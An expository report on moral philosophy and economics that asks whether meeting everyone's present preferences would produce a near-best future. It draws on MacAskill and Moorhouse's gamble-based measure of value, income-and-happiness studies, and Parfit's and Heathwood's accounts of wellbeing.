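# Whether satisfying everyone's present preferences would make a near-best future

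## The question and how the value of a future is measured

Advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, might one day make the world so rich that everyone alive could have most of what they want while using few resources. This report asks whether satisfying the actual, present preferences of everyone alive today would produce a near-best future, meaning one with at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. The question belongs to moral philosophy and draws on the theory of wellbeing (what makes a life go well), population ethics (how to compare worlds with different numbers of people) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions).

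In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue against a version of the claim that satisfying everyone's present preferences would make a near-best future, which they call a "eutopia". They wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They conclude that the future could fall dramatically short of what was possible even if humanity avoids the obvious catastrophes, becomes enormously rich, and gives everyone today most of what they want for themselves.

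Many people would find that surprising. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Introducing Better Futures* that someone asked to picture utopia might describe today's society without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things people currently want, though he cites no survey for this. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse describes a more deliberate supporter, who cares little about scale, wants their own corner of the world to be as they like it, and asks of the rest only that it contain nothing morally repugnant. He thinks such positions are less tenable than they look, though "not totally doomed".

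### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a specific version of the attractive picture, which they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that does not harm others and choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is an unspoiled natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

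The moral view that goes with this picture is "easygoing liberalism". Easygoing liberals know that a rich, free world would be seriously lacking by the standards of many religious and conservative outlooks. But they care essentially about people getting to live the lives they want, whichever lives they choose. On this view, abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for at least a mostly-great future, meaning one with 50% or more of the value of the best future.

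An easygoing liberal can think poorly of the present. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes a person with severe chronic pain whose career, relationships and sense of purpose are all in order. Their quality of life is low, but one effective cure would bring it close to ideal. Perhaps the world is similar, and abundance will soon end the poverty, war and misery of farmed animals that make it so much worse than it could be.

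Common-sense utopia is a favorable test case for the claim because it includes goods that satisfying everyone's present preferences might not bring about. It has a hundred billion people, about twelve times the number now alive, and satisfying present preferences need not create many of those lives. It also includes happiness and decent treatment of animals by stipulation, but everyone could get what they ask for in a world that lacked either. If common-sense utopia falls far short of the best, a future that only gives today's eight billion people what they want for themselves is unlikely to do better.

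### Measuring a future with gambles

Goodness has no built-in unit, so saying that one future is "half as good" as another requires defining one. Moorhouse and MacAskill do this with gambles. They assign value 1 to a best feasible future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, and value 0 to extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. The value of any other future F is the probability *p* at which F for certain is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The gamble's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so v(F) = *p*.

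The same rule defines ratios of value. Future X is worth twice future Y if an even gamble between X and extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain, because ½ × v(X) + ½ × 0 = v(Y).

Calling a future "near-best" is a strong claim, because it implies that having that future for certain is better than an 89% chance of the best feasible future and an 11% chance of extinction. A future that only just counts as mostly great is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Neither threshold marks a jump in value. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55, or from 0.9 to 1.

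Behind the method stands a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which economists normally apply to one person's preferences and which the essay applies to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. The ranking has to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
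- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.

Numbers can then represent the ranking, and only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting extinction at 0 is therefore a convention, and futures worse than extinction get negative numbers.

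These fractions affect what to work on. MacAskill assumes, roughly in line with his own views, an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a value of 0.1 for the future if it does. Removing the risk of extinction would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. If survival reliably brought abundance, and abundance reliably brought a future worth 0.9, removing the risk would add 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08, so the priority would reverse.

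### A sure thing against a 10% chance of the best

On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction is worth 0.1. The choice between that gamble and a certain common-sense utopia therefore depends on whether common-sense utopia scores above or below 0.1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill report that their intuition strongly favours common-sense utopia, and most readers will probably agree, but they conclude on reflection that the intuition is mistaken. To illustrate, they stipulate (rather than estimate) that common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 on moral views that put a fairly low ceiling on how good the world can get, and 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling, on which more resources used well always add more value. With 0.8, the sure thing is worth eight times the gamble. With 0.0001,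 the gamble is worth a thousand times the sure thing, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best future would beat common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill side against this firm intuition partly because value may behave like a product of many factors, so that one serious mistake, perhaps one that nobody living in that world would notice, can lose most of the total. They also go through the forms that a moral view can take and find few plausible ones on which a near-best future is easy to reach. A reader could instead treat the intuition as evidence against any view that prefers the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that it seems fanatical to value a 0.001% chance of a near-best future above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They take this as a reason to consider views on which value has a ceiling, though they argue that most of those also make a near-best future hard to reach.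 The disagreement depends mainly on how far to trust intuitions about gambles this large.

There is some reason to distrust our recoil from a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction. The scale depends only on which prospect it would be better to have come about. MacAskill notes that a person may hope for a gamble while thinking it wrong to choose it, because taking huge risks on other people's behalf may be wrong whatever the odds. Some of the recoil surely comes from this objection, and to that extent it is weak evidence of how close common-sense utopia is to the best future.

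### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as close in value to the best, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range. To make this precise, they take a reasonable probability distribution over how the future could go, given survival, and assume that people who want to bring about whatever is best push no harder for it than they do today. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that distribution, say under 1%.

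The assumption about effort is important. The essay compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island, where success depends on the island's size, the navigation, and whether a few small boats can get there if the ship does not. Fussiness concerns only the island's size, so someone with a fussy view may still expect a wonderful future if they expect people to work out what is best and pursue it.

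Easygoingness is also slightly different from the claim under test. If all that matters is that people now alive get what they want, then the claim is true. But a view that says this would still be fussy if worlds where this happens were rare.

### What "everyone gets what they want" could mean

Three standards hide in the phrase, and it is easy to defend one of them with reasons that support only another.

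The narrowest standard is the self-interested one. Everyone alive gets most of what they want for their own lives and the lives of those close to them: health, a long life, a home, good company, and something interesting to do. This is the standard Moorhouse and MacAskill attack. They set aside what morally motivated people might do in such a world and treat that as a separate argument for optimism. A society could fully meet the self-interested standard and still keep billions of animals in misery, as long as nobody's life went worse because of it.

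A full-preference standard adds people's altruistic preferences, which are their wants about strangers, animals and the world at large. Abundance helps less with these. Two people who each want a house can both have one. But if one person wants the distant stars kept forever as a nature reserve, and another wants flourishing lives spread across them, no amount of wealth can fully satisfy both, because they care about the same stars. A population with clashing ideals can therefore meet the standard at most to some degree.

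Under the reflective standard, people get what they now want, and their later wants also count as they keep learning, arguing and changing their minds. This is the most promising of the three standards, since a society that starts well short of the best future could still move towards it. It is also the most vulnerable to early mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of errors includes a first generation that uses its power to fix its unreflective values permanently. Unlike the other two standards, the reflective standard also depends on reflection leading enough people towards what is actually best.

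So an objection that defeats the self-interested standard may not defeat the reflective one. And even if people would eventually reach a near-best future through reflection, that doesn't show that satisfying their present preferences would have been enough.

### Where the scale gives out

The gamble method needs a complete ranking, and MacAskill calls completeness "a very substantive assumption". Someone comparing a future of quiet, contented villages with a future of restless exploration might judge that neither is better. They might also deny that the two are equally good, because making the villages very slightly nicer would not make that future the better one. For this person, the value of a future may not correspond to a single probability. There may instead be a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.95, within which the gamble is neither better than the sure thing, nor worse, nor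 equally good. There is then no answer to whether that future counts as near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave these views out without calling them unreasonable, and they point to work by Erik Carlson showing that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement. Views that reject the idea of an impartially better outcome are excluded altogether.

The top of the scale is also a choice. A best feasible future is one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, and a different percentile would change every fraction below it. In a toy model from the essay, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. A future at the 75th percentile then scores about 0.034, which is 7% of the score at the 99.9th percentile (about 0.48), roughly 5% of the score at the 99.99th (about 0.64), and 3.4% of a perfect score.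 The choice of benchmark doesn't change the verdict on this future, but it could for one near the 50% or 90% line.

MacAskill takes the percentile from the expectations of an observer much better informed than anyone now alive, though still ignorant of how chaotic processes will turn out. If it came from each reader's own expectations, nobody could be mistaken about how good the best feasible future is. Using this observer also keeps the benchmark fixed. Otherwise, any action that improved every possible future would raise the benchmark too.

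Each moral view has its own best feasible future, so averaging scores across views can mislead. Someone who splits their confidence equally among three views, two that score common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one that scores it at 0.0001, gets an average of about 0.53, just inside the "mostly great" range. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate this figure but reject the method, because setting 0 and 1 at the same two outcomes for every view assumes that all the views agree on how much is at stake between them. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone averaging this way would have had to respond by cutting the weight of the view that value has no ceiling to less than a billionth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd.

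A future with a low share of the best possible value need not be a bad one to live in. On a view where value grows in step with resources, the same discovery cut common-sense utopia's share by a factor of a billion without making any life in it worse. Moorhouse warns of a "missing mood" here, because a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value sounds barren or neutral but could be wildly better than the present world. Its joy, freedom and discovery "would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good we have achieved".

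## How cheaply everyone's present wants could be met

Self-interested wants seem to take few resources to meet, because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. A first warm coat matters a great deal, but a tenth hardly matters. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility is a number for how fully a person's wants are met and marginal utility is what one more unit of consumption adds to it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes this as the usual pattern for self-interested preferences, while altruistic ones fade more slowly or not at all.

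How cheap the self-interested wants are depends on how fast marginal utility falls, and two ordinary-looking curves give wildly different bills.

### Two curves

Let *c* be a person's consumption, measured in multiples of a bare minimum at which utility is 0. The two utility curves are u(c) = 1 − 1/c and u(c) = ln c, the natural logarithm.

| Consumption *c* | 1 − 1/c | ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
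| 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

If a person's utility is 1 − 1/c, where c is their consumption, it never passes 1. Raising c from 1 to 10 gets them 90% of the way to that limit, and raising it to 100 gets them 99% of the way, so someone at c = 100 would gain almost nothing from consuming more. If utility is ln c, there is no limit, and every tenfold increase adds the same 2.30, so going from 100 to 1,000 is worth as much as going from 1 to 10. Marginal utility diminishes in both cases (as 1/c² and 1/c), so diminishing returns alone tell us very little about how much consumption it would take to meet people's wants.

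Even if utility has a ceiling, getting close to it can take a lot of consumption. The curves 1 − 1/c and ln c both belong to a family that economists write as u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where γ sets how fast marginal utility falls. The first has γ = 2, and the second is the limit as γ approaches 1. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, but reaching 90% of it takes ten times the bare minimum consumption when γ = 2, a hundred times when γ = 1.5, and ten billion times when γ = 1.1.

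### The energy bill

Energy is a reasonable stand-in for resources in a very advanced economy, because people with enough of it can recycle materials, grow food and run machines. If each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive had a constant supply of one megawatt, about 400 times the average person's energy use today, the total would be 8.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so humanity would need roughly two parts in a hundred billion of its output.

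If everyone stayed on Earth, using that much power would release about 16 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, more than four times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Most of the machinery would have to be in space, or people could use a tenth as much power, which is still about forty times today's average.

If one kilowatt is the bare minimum, a person with a megawatt has *c* = 1,000. With utility 1 − 1/c, that person has 99.9% of the utility that consumption could ever give them. With utility ln c, which has no maximum, the megawatt can only be compared with some larger allotment. If today's population split the Sun's entire output equally, each person would have about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts and a utility of 31.5. The megawatt gives 6.9, or 22% of that. Reaching 90% would take around 4% of an equal share of the Sun's output, or two billion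 megawatts per person.

Probably few people alive today have wants on that scale, so counting only present preferences reduces the resources needed to satisfy everyone. But some wants do grow in step with resources. Forethought's examples include preferring 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collecting galaxies for their own sake. The first is not so unusual, since many people would like not to die, and each further year of life takes resources. Forethought also points out that people can have both kinds of want at once, so that ordinary goods satisfy most of what they want while they are poor, but once they are rich, only the wants that require far more resources are left.

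### What money does for wellbeing now

Surveys of income and happiness give some idea of which curve is nearer the truth. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) asked 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" on their phones at random moments, and collected 1,725,994 answers on a sliding scale. Average wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, which matches the shape of ln c, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

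The result contradicted a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising once income reaches about $75,000. That study used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people on high incomes already gave the best possible answers, so the questions could not detect any further improvement.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). They found that happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then stayed flat only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. They suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, perhaps heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster with log income above $100,000 than below.

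All of these effects are small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale in households on $250,000 than in households on $15,000. That is roughly four points for each tenfold rise in income, so if the trend continued, making someone a thousand times richer would add about twelve. Nobody can know whether it does continue, because the top income group in the phone data, households on more than $500,000, starts at only about 33 times $15,000. The scale also ends at "Very good", so reported happiness must level off at some point even if wellbeing keeps rising.

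Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 people on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy samples, of 2,129 and 49 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, life satisfaction averaged just above 4 out of 7 among people on low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest, and the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. The smaller sample is probably the one Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe, drawn from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, so it is old as well as small. Nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment. Happiness may also level off at the top, since Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* cites a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in seventeen countries in which wealth beyond the first million barely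 predicted happiness.

These are all comparisons between richer and poorer people, who differ in many other ways. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who becomes rich. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared people who had the same chances but won different amounts. Their results suggest that money does more for how people judge their lives than for how they feel. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were too small to distinguish from zero. With the prizes converted into yearly income, the effect on life satisfaction matched the usual gap between richer and poorer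 people, but the effects on happiness and mental health were only a third of the usual gaps.

A recent American trial of cash payments to poor families found less benefit than many expected. In *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing*, Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,000 low-income mothers of newborns to receive either $333 or $20 a month. Over three years, the larger payment brought no statistically significant improvement in reported hardship and, if anything, slightly increased mothers' distress. This is a reason not to expect much from modest sums, but it is weak evidence against the logarithmic curve. The difference between the two payments was about 17% of the average household's income. At the rate Killingsworth and colleagues found, a 17% rise in income would add around 0.3 points out of 100, which a trial this size would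 probably fail to detect.

What money buys today may also be a poor guide to what abundance would bring. Money can't buy a cure for most dementia now, but future medicine might offer one. Abundance might also do less for people than money does today. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and how they felt, and a society could give people plenty of goods but little control.

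### Keynes's forecast

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above others. He thought that relative needs might be insatiable, but that societies would soon meet the absolute ones and people would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, largely out of habit.

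Keynes was about right on income. Output per head in Britain and the United States has grown roughly four- to sixfold since he wrote, despite a world war and a much larger population. But working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. American workers put in around 2,300 hours a year at the end of the 1920s and around 1,800 now, and German workers average about 1,340. The 15-hour week he predicted would be 780 hours a year.

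A higher wage makes people richer, which is a reason to work less, but it also means they give up more pay for each hour off. On the ln c curve these effects cancel exactly, so people who can choose their hours work as long as before. On the 1 − 1/c curve, if every hour of work is equally tiresome, multiplying the wage by five cuts working time by more than half. The change in American working hours lies between these two predictions, somewhat closer to that of ln c. This isn't clean evidence, since taxes, employers' insistence on full-time jobs and the pleasures of work also affect hours, and new goods such as antibiotics and air travel created wants that Keynes could not have listed.

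### Wants that more wealth cannot meet

Keynes's relative needs make up much of what the economist Fred Hirsch later called positional goods, whose worth to their owner depends on other people having less. If everyone wants to be among the richest tenth, nine people in ten will be disappointed, however rich they all become. People can reduce this disappointment by competing on different scales. For example, the best singer in a village may not care who has the biggest house. But technology can also give people more to compete over, as in Forethought's example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than their rival.

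Studies of individuals can't easily separate the effect of being richer than before from the effect of being richer than others, because a lottery winner becomes both. Universal abundance would leave everyone's rank unchanged. Using data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties, Yu and Chen (2016) found in *Income and Well-Being* that higher absolute and relative income were both associated with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive emotion. This suggests that universal abundance would reduce negative emotion more than it would increase positive emotion.

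Richer countries are generally happier, which wouldn't be so if happiness depended only on people's rank within their own country. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used surveys of 177,948 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023, and linked national income to everyday emotions as well as life satisfaction. They argue that earlier studies found little link with emotions partly because those studies asked yes-or-no questions. Their data can't establish cause, though, and people have argued about whether growth makes a country happier since 1974, when the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had not become happier as their country grew richer. The paper also cites work by Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor that found no significant long-run link between growth and happiness in ten European countries.

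Other wants go unmet because they depend on what somebody else does. A man wants his former wife back, or a mother wants her grown-up son to keep the family's faith. Wealth can't satisfy either want without overriding the other person. The economist Amartya Sen showed in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) that the problem is more general. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, one prudish and one lewd. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, for the good it might do him, and his second choice is to read it himself.

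Suppose each person should have the final say over whether he reads the book when the other is not reading it. Then nobody reading is better than the prude reading, because the prude prefers it, and the lewd reading is better than nobody reading, because the lewd prefers it. But both of them prefer the prude reading to the lewd reading. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others, so any choice either overrules one man on his own reading or rejects a preference both men share. More copies would not resolve the conflict, because each man cares about what the other reads, though the two might still strike a bargain.

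Religious and political aims often conflict even when resources are plentiful. Forethought gives the example of two people who agree that worship matters enormously but worship different gods, so no single act of worship serves both. Two temples are enough if each only wants to practise their own religion, but if each wants everyone to practise it, at most one of them can succeed. Plentiful land does not by itself settle a dispute about a particular holy city, or about whether a country should have religious law.

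### Leaving some wants out

One response is to stop counting wants about what other people get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern how these go to others. He argued that a government that weighs everyone's wants equally should ignore external preferences, because otherwise some people count twice. If non-swimmers support a new pool because they admire athletes, their preferences are added to the swimmers' own. If people oppose a theatre because they think actors immoral, theatregoers lose out because of other people's disapproval.

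This is a good argument about how a state should treat its citizens, but it doesn't show that external preferences aren't wants. A society that follows Dworkin's rule satisfies everyone's personal preferences. That is close to the self-interested standard and well short of giving everyone what they want. The rule excludes kind wishes as well as hostile ones. Someone who wants an end to factory farming, or wants strangers in another country to have enough to eat, has an external preference.

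Dropping only the hostile wants would keep these, but somebody would then have to decide which wants should count, and that takes a moral judgement that can't be derived from the wants themselves. A wish to humiliate one's neighbour is an easy case, but the judgement soon gets harder. A wish that one's grandchildren grow up in a devout country might come from love, yet satisfying it might still mean controlling people who want to live otherwise.

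How much unmet preferences about other people reduce someone's total satisfaction depends on the person. For someone who mainly wants a long, comfortable and interesting life, a few unmet preferences about the neighbours matter little, and a megawatt of power might well bring them past 90% of what they want. A devout person whose strongest wish is for their country to live under God's law could have the same house, health and power supply and still lack what they care about most.

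## Whether getting what you want makes your life go well

Even if abundance does take people past 90% of what they want for themselves, whether their lives go well depends on what wellbeing is. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) explains that philosophers use the word for whatever is good for a person in itself, as opposed to things like wealth that are good only for what they lead to. Philosophers disagree about which things are good in themselves, and the disagreement matters much more for a very advanced society than for ours.

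### Three accounts of wellbeing

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his division:

- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it.
- The objective list account: some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of beauty.
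- The preference account, which Parfit calls desire fulfilment: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.

A man's friends might all secretly despise him without his ever finding out. According to hedonism, this doesn't make him worse off as long as it never affects how he feels. According to the preference account, he is worse off if he wants real friends. If friendship is on the objective list, he is worse off even if he doesn't care whether his friends are real.

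Hedonists also have to explain what makes an experience pleasant, and Parfit thinks the answer involves wants. Quenching a thirst and solving an intellectual problem don't have a feeling in common, but people want both experiences while they are having them. On this version of hedonism, the best state of mind is the one a person prefers to be in, even if nobody would call it pleasant. Near the end of his life, for example, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric.

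For most people today, similar things make life go well on all three accounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that money, education and health help on each of them, and that the things on objective lists usually make people happier too. They call this overlap a contingent fact about our world. People happen to want company, enjoy it, and do many worthwhile things with others.

A civilisation that could redesign minds could separate pleasure from satisfied desires, and both from goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine "happiness machines", blissful beings with no real autonomy or growth. A future full of them might be wonderful on hedonism, but on an objective list account it might lose almost everything of value. Designers could also make beings who get everything they want and feel hardly anything. Existing people might face the same choice about their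 own minds. A drug that kept everyone euphoric whatever happened to them would be an enormous gain on simple hedonism, but it would do little for anyone's knowledge or friendships, and few people now want it.

### Which wants count

The preference account of wellbeing seems to give the best support to the view that satisfying everyone's present preferences would be enough for a near-best future. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, people who have what they want are doing well. But people want many things that have nothing to do with their own lives, and getting those things may not make their lives go better.

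Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later does, but Parfit never hears of it. If satisfying any of a person's wants makes their life go better, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. He therefore suggests counting only people's wants about their own lives, a view he calls the Success Theory.

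The Success Theory excludes more than preferences about strangers. Suppose an exile who has lost contact with his children wants their lives to go well, and one of them dies in an avalanche without his knowing. On this theory, the death is not bad for him. But if his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. So even some self-interested preferences may not affect our own wellbeing. Someone who wants factory farming to end may live to see it end, and billions of animals may be much better off, without that person's own life going any better.

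The restriction may also be too tight. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood gives the example of a devoted fan whose team wins. The win seems good for the fan, though the fan's desire was about the team. He thinks nobody has found a generally accepted way to distinguish the fan's case from the sympathetic traveller's.

### Adding up wants or judging a whole life

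Another question is how to combine a person's many wants into a judgment of how well their life goes. One method is to add up the satisfied wants and subtract the unsatisfied ones, weighting each by its strength. Parfit objects with an imagined case in which he injects you with a drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and the dose brings no pleasure. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

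Suppose Parfit addicts you to a drug and gives you a dose every morning. Each day, your satisfied craving has a strength of 10 and your frustrated wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Over forty years, or about 14,600 mornings, the addiction adds 14,600 × (10 − 2) = 116,800 to your total preference satisfaction. If a higher total meant a better life, Parfit would have done you a great favour. He thinks this is absurd, and suggests counting only "global" preferences, which are about your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be addicted, so on this view the addiction makes your life worse.

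Heathwood doubts that the story of the addict makes sense. The addict must strongly want the injection, know they are getting it and go on wanting it throughout, yet feel no pleasure. If the injection is pleasant, he argues, the addict is like someone who craves coffee every morning and always has some.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood gives an answer that I think most readers will find more convincing. People can "want" something merely in the sense that they are disposed to go after it, or in the sense that it really appeals to them. He borrows the case of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees that is off. Turning them on seems to do him no good. If the addict's craving is like that urge, satisfying it doesn't help either, and only wants of the second kind should count. This distinction also makes it harder for a society to find out what people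 want, because their purchases and other actions show what they go after, but not always what appeals to them.

Judging by global preferences has its own problem. Heathwood describes someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. He prefers this outcome overall, so a theory that looks only at his global preferences seems to imply that dying was best for him. Adding up satisfied wants avoids this implication, because by dying he loses the satisfactions he would have had later.

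The two methods differ most in how they rank long lives. Parfit compares fifty marvellous years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. Any positive amount per year eventually adds up to more than the fifty years, but he thinks the short life would be better for him. Heathwood replies that a life twice as long and 95% as good in each year seems better than the fifty years, and that one can repeat this step until each year is barely worth living.

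By my arithmetic, it takes about ninety steps to reduce the quality to 1% of the original, at which point the life is 6 × 10²⁸ years long, so Parfit's drab life may not be possible in practice. But ten steps give a life of 51,200 years at 60% of the original quality, with about 613 times the original total. If such lives become possible, and adding up satisfaction is the right method, someone who is content with fifty marvellous years gets less than 0.2% of the satisfaction available. If what counts is instead their considered preference about their whole life, they may lose nothing.

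### Mistaken and pointless wants

People often want things that are bad for them. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Heathwood argues that this is no reason to reject the view that getting what you actually want makes your life go well. He gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted. Heathwood says that quenching his thirst is good in itself, but the water makes him ill, and the illness frustrates many of his other wants. We can therefore explain why drinking was a mistake using only the wants he actually has. The same explanation applies to avoiding the dentist.

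Heathwood also requires that a person still want a thing while they have it. If an advertisement makes you want a gadget and the want disappears when the gadget arrives, you gain nothing. If you still want the gadget once you have it, he thinks it does benefit you, even though the advertisement gave you the desire.

Heathwood counts the wants people actually have, not the ones they would have if they were better informed, but he counts them over a whole lifetime rather than only in the present. If a society gives people in forty years what they want today, anyone who has changed their mind by then gains nothing. His theory therefore favours a society that keeps up with people's changing wants over one that satisfies only the wants they have today.

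Pointless wants are a harder case for the preference account. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass would be good for this man, though he thought we would first look for some other explanation for his behavior, such as a neurosis. Parfit adds to the example that the man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. On the preference account, a life of counting grass could still be better for him.

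Heathwood accepts this. He says that wellbeing is only one scale on which we rank lives, and that the grass-counter does badly on others, such as achievement. You might find the life pathetic and still admit that it is going well for him. He says the same about a terrorist who delights in making children suffer, and suggests that part of what outrages us is that such a terrible person is doing so well.

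I think this is a reasonable reply, but Heathwood also points out that a situation isn't necessarily good just because everyone in it is doing well. He thinks the value of an outcome may also depend on whether people deserve their wellbeing, and perhaps on whether it comes from something worthwhile. A planet of contented grass-counters could then have very high wellbeing and still be a poor use of a planet. So his view makes it easier to argue that satisfying people's wants gives them wellbeing, but harder to argue that their wellbeing makes the future near-best. Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters avoids the second difficulty, but has to accept that the planet of grass-counters might be close to ideal.

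### What a better-informed self would want

Many philosophers replace actual wants with idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want with full information and careful reflection. Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as informed if the person would still have it after learning all the relevant facts and correcting any logical errors. John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as the ones they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. When he added up different people's preferences, he also left out hostile ones, such as those arising from sadism or envy.

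In Peter Railton's version (1986), what is good for you is what your fully informed self would want your actual self to want. This avoids a problem with relying on what your informed self wants for itself, since someone who already knows how every novel ends may not want to read one but may still want you to.

With enough information, the thirsty man no longer wants to drink from the river, but the grass-counter may still want to count grass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* describes him as accepting that his results are useless and interest nobody, so his aim passes Brandt's test. Henry Sidgwick developed an informed-desire account in the nineteenth century but, as Parfit notes, later rejected it. Sidgwick concluded that a person's good is what they would want if their desires were in harmony with reason. That could exclude the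 grass-counting, but only by appealing to a standard beyond the person's wants.

The philosopher David Enoch (2005) asks why a believer in the preference account should idealise at all. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for you, it isn't obvious why your uninformed wants should need correcting. One reply is that wants often rest on assumptions. The man at the river wants clean water, so telling him about the pollution helps him get what he already wanted. This reply works less well when information gives someone a new want.

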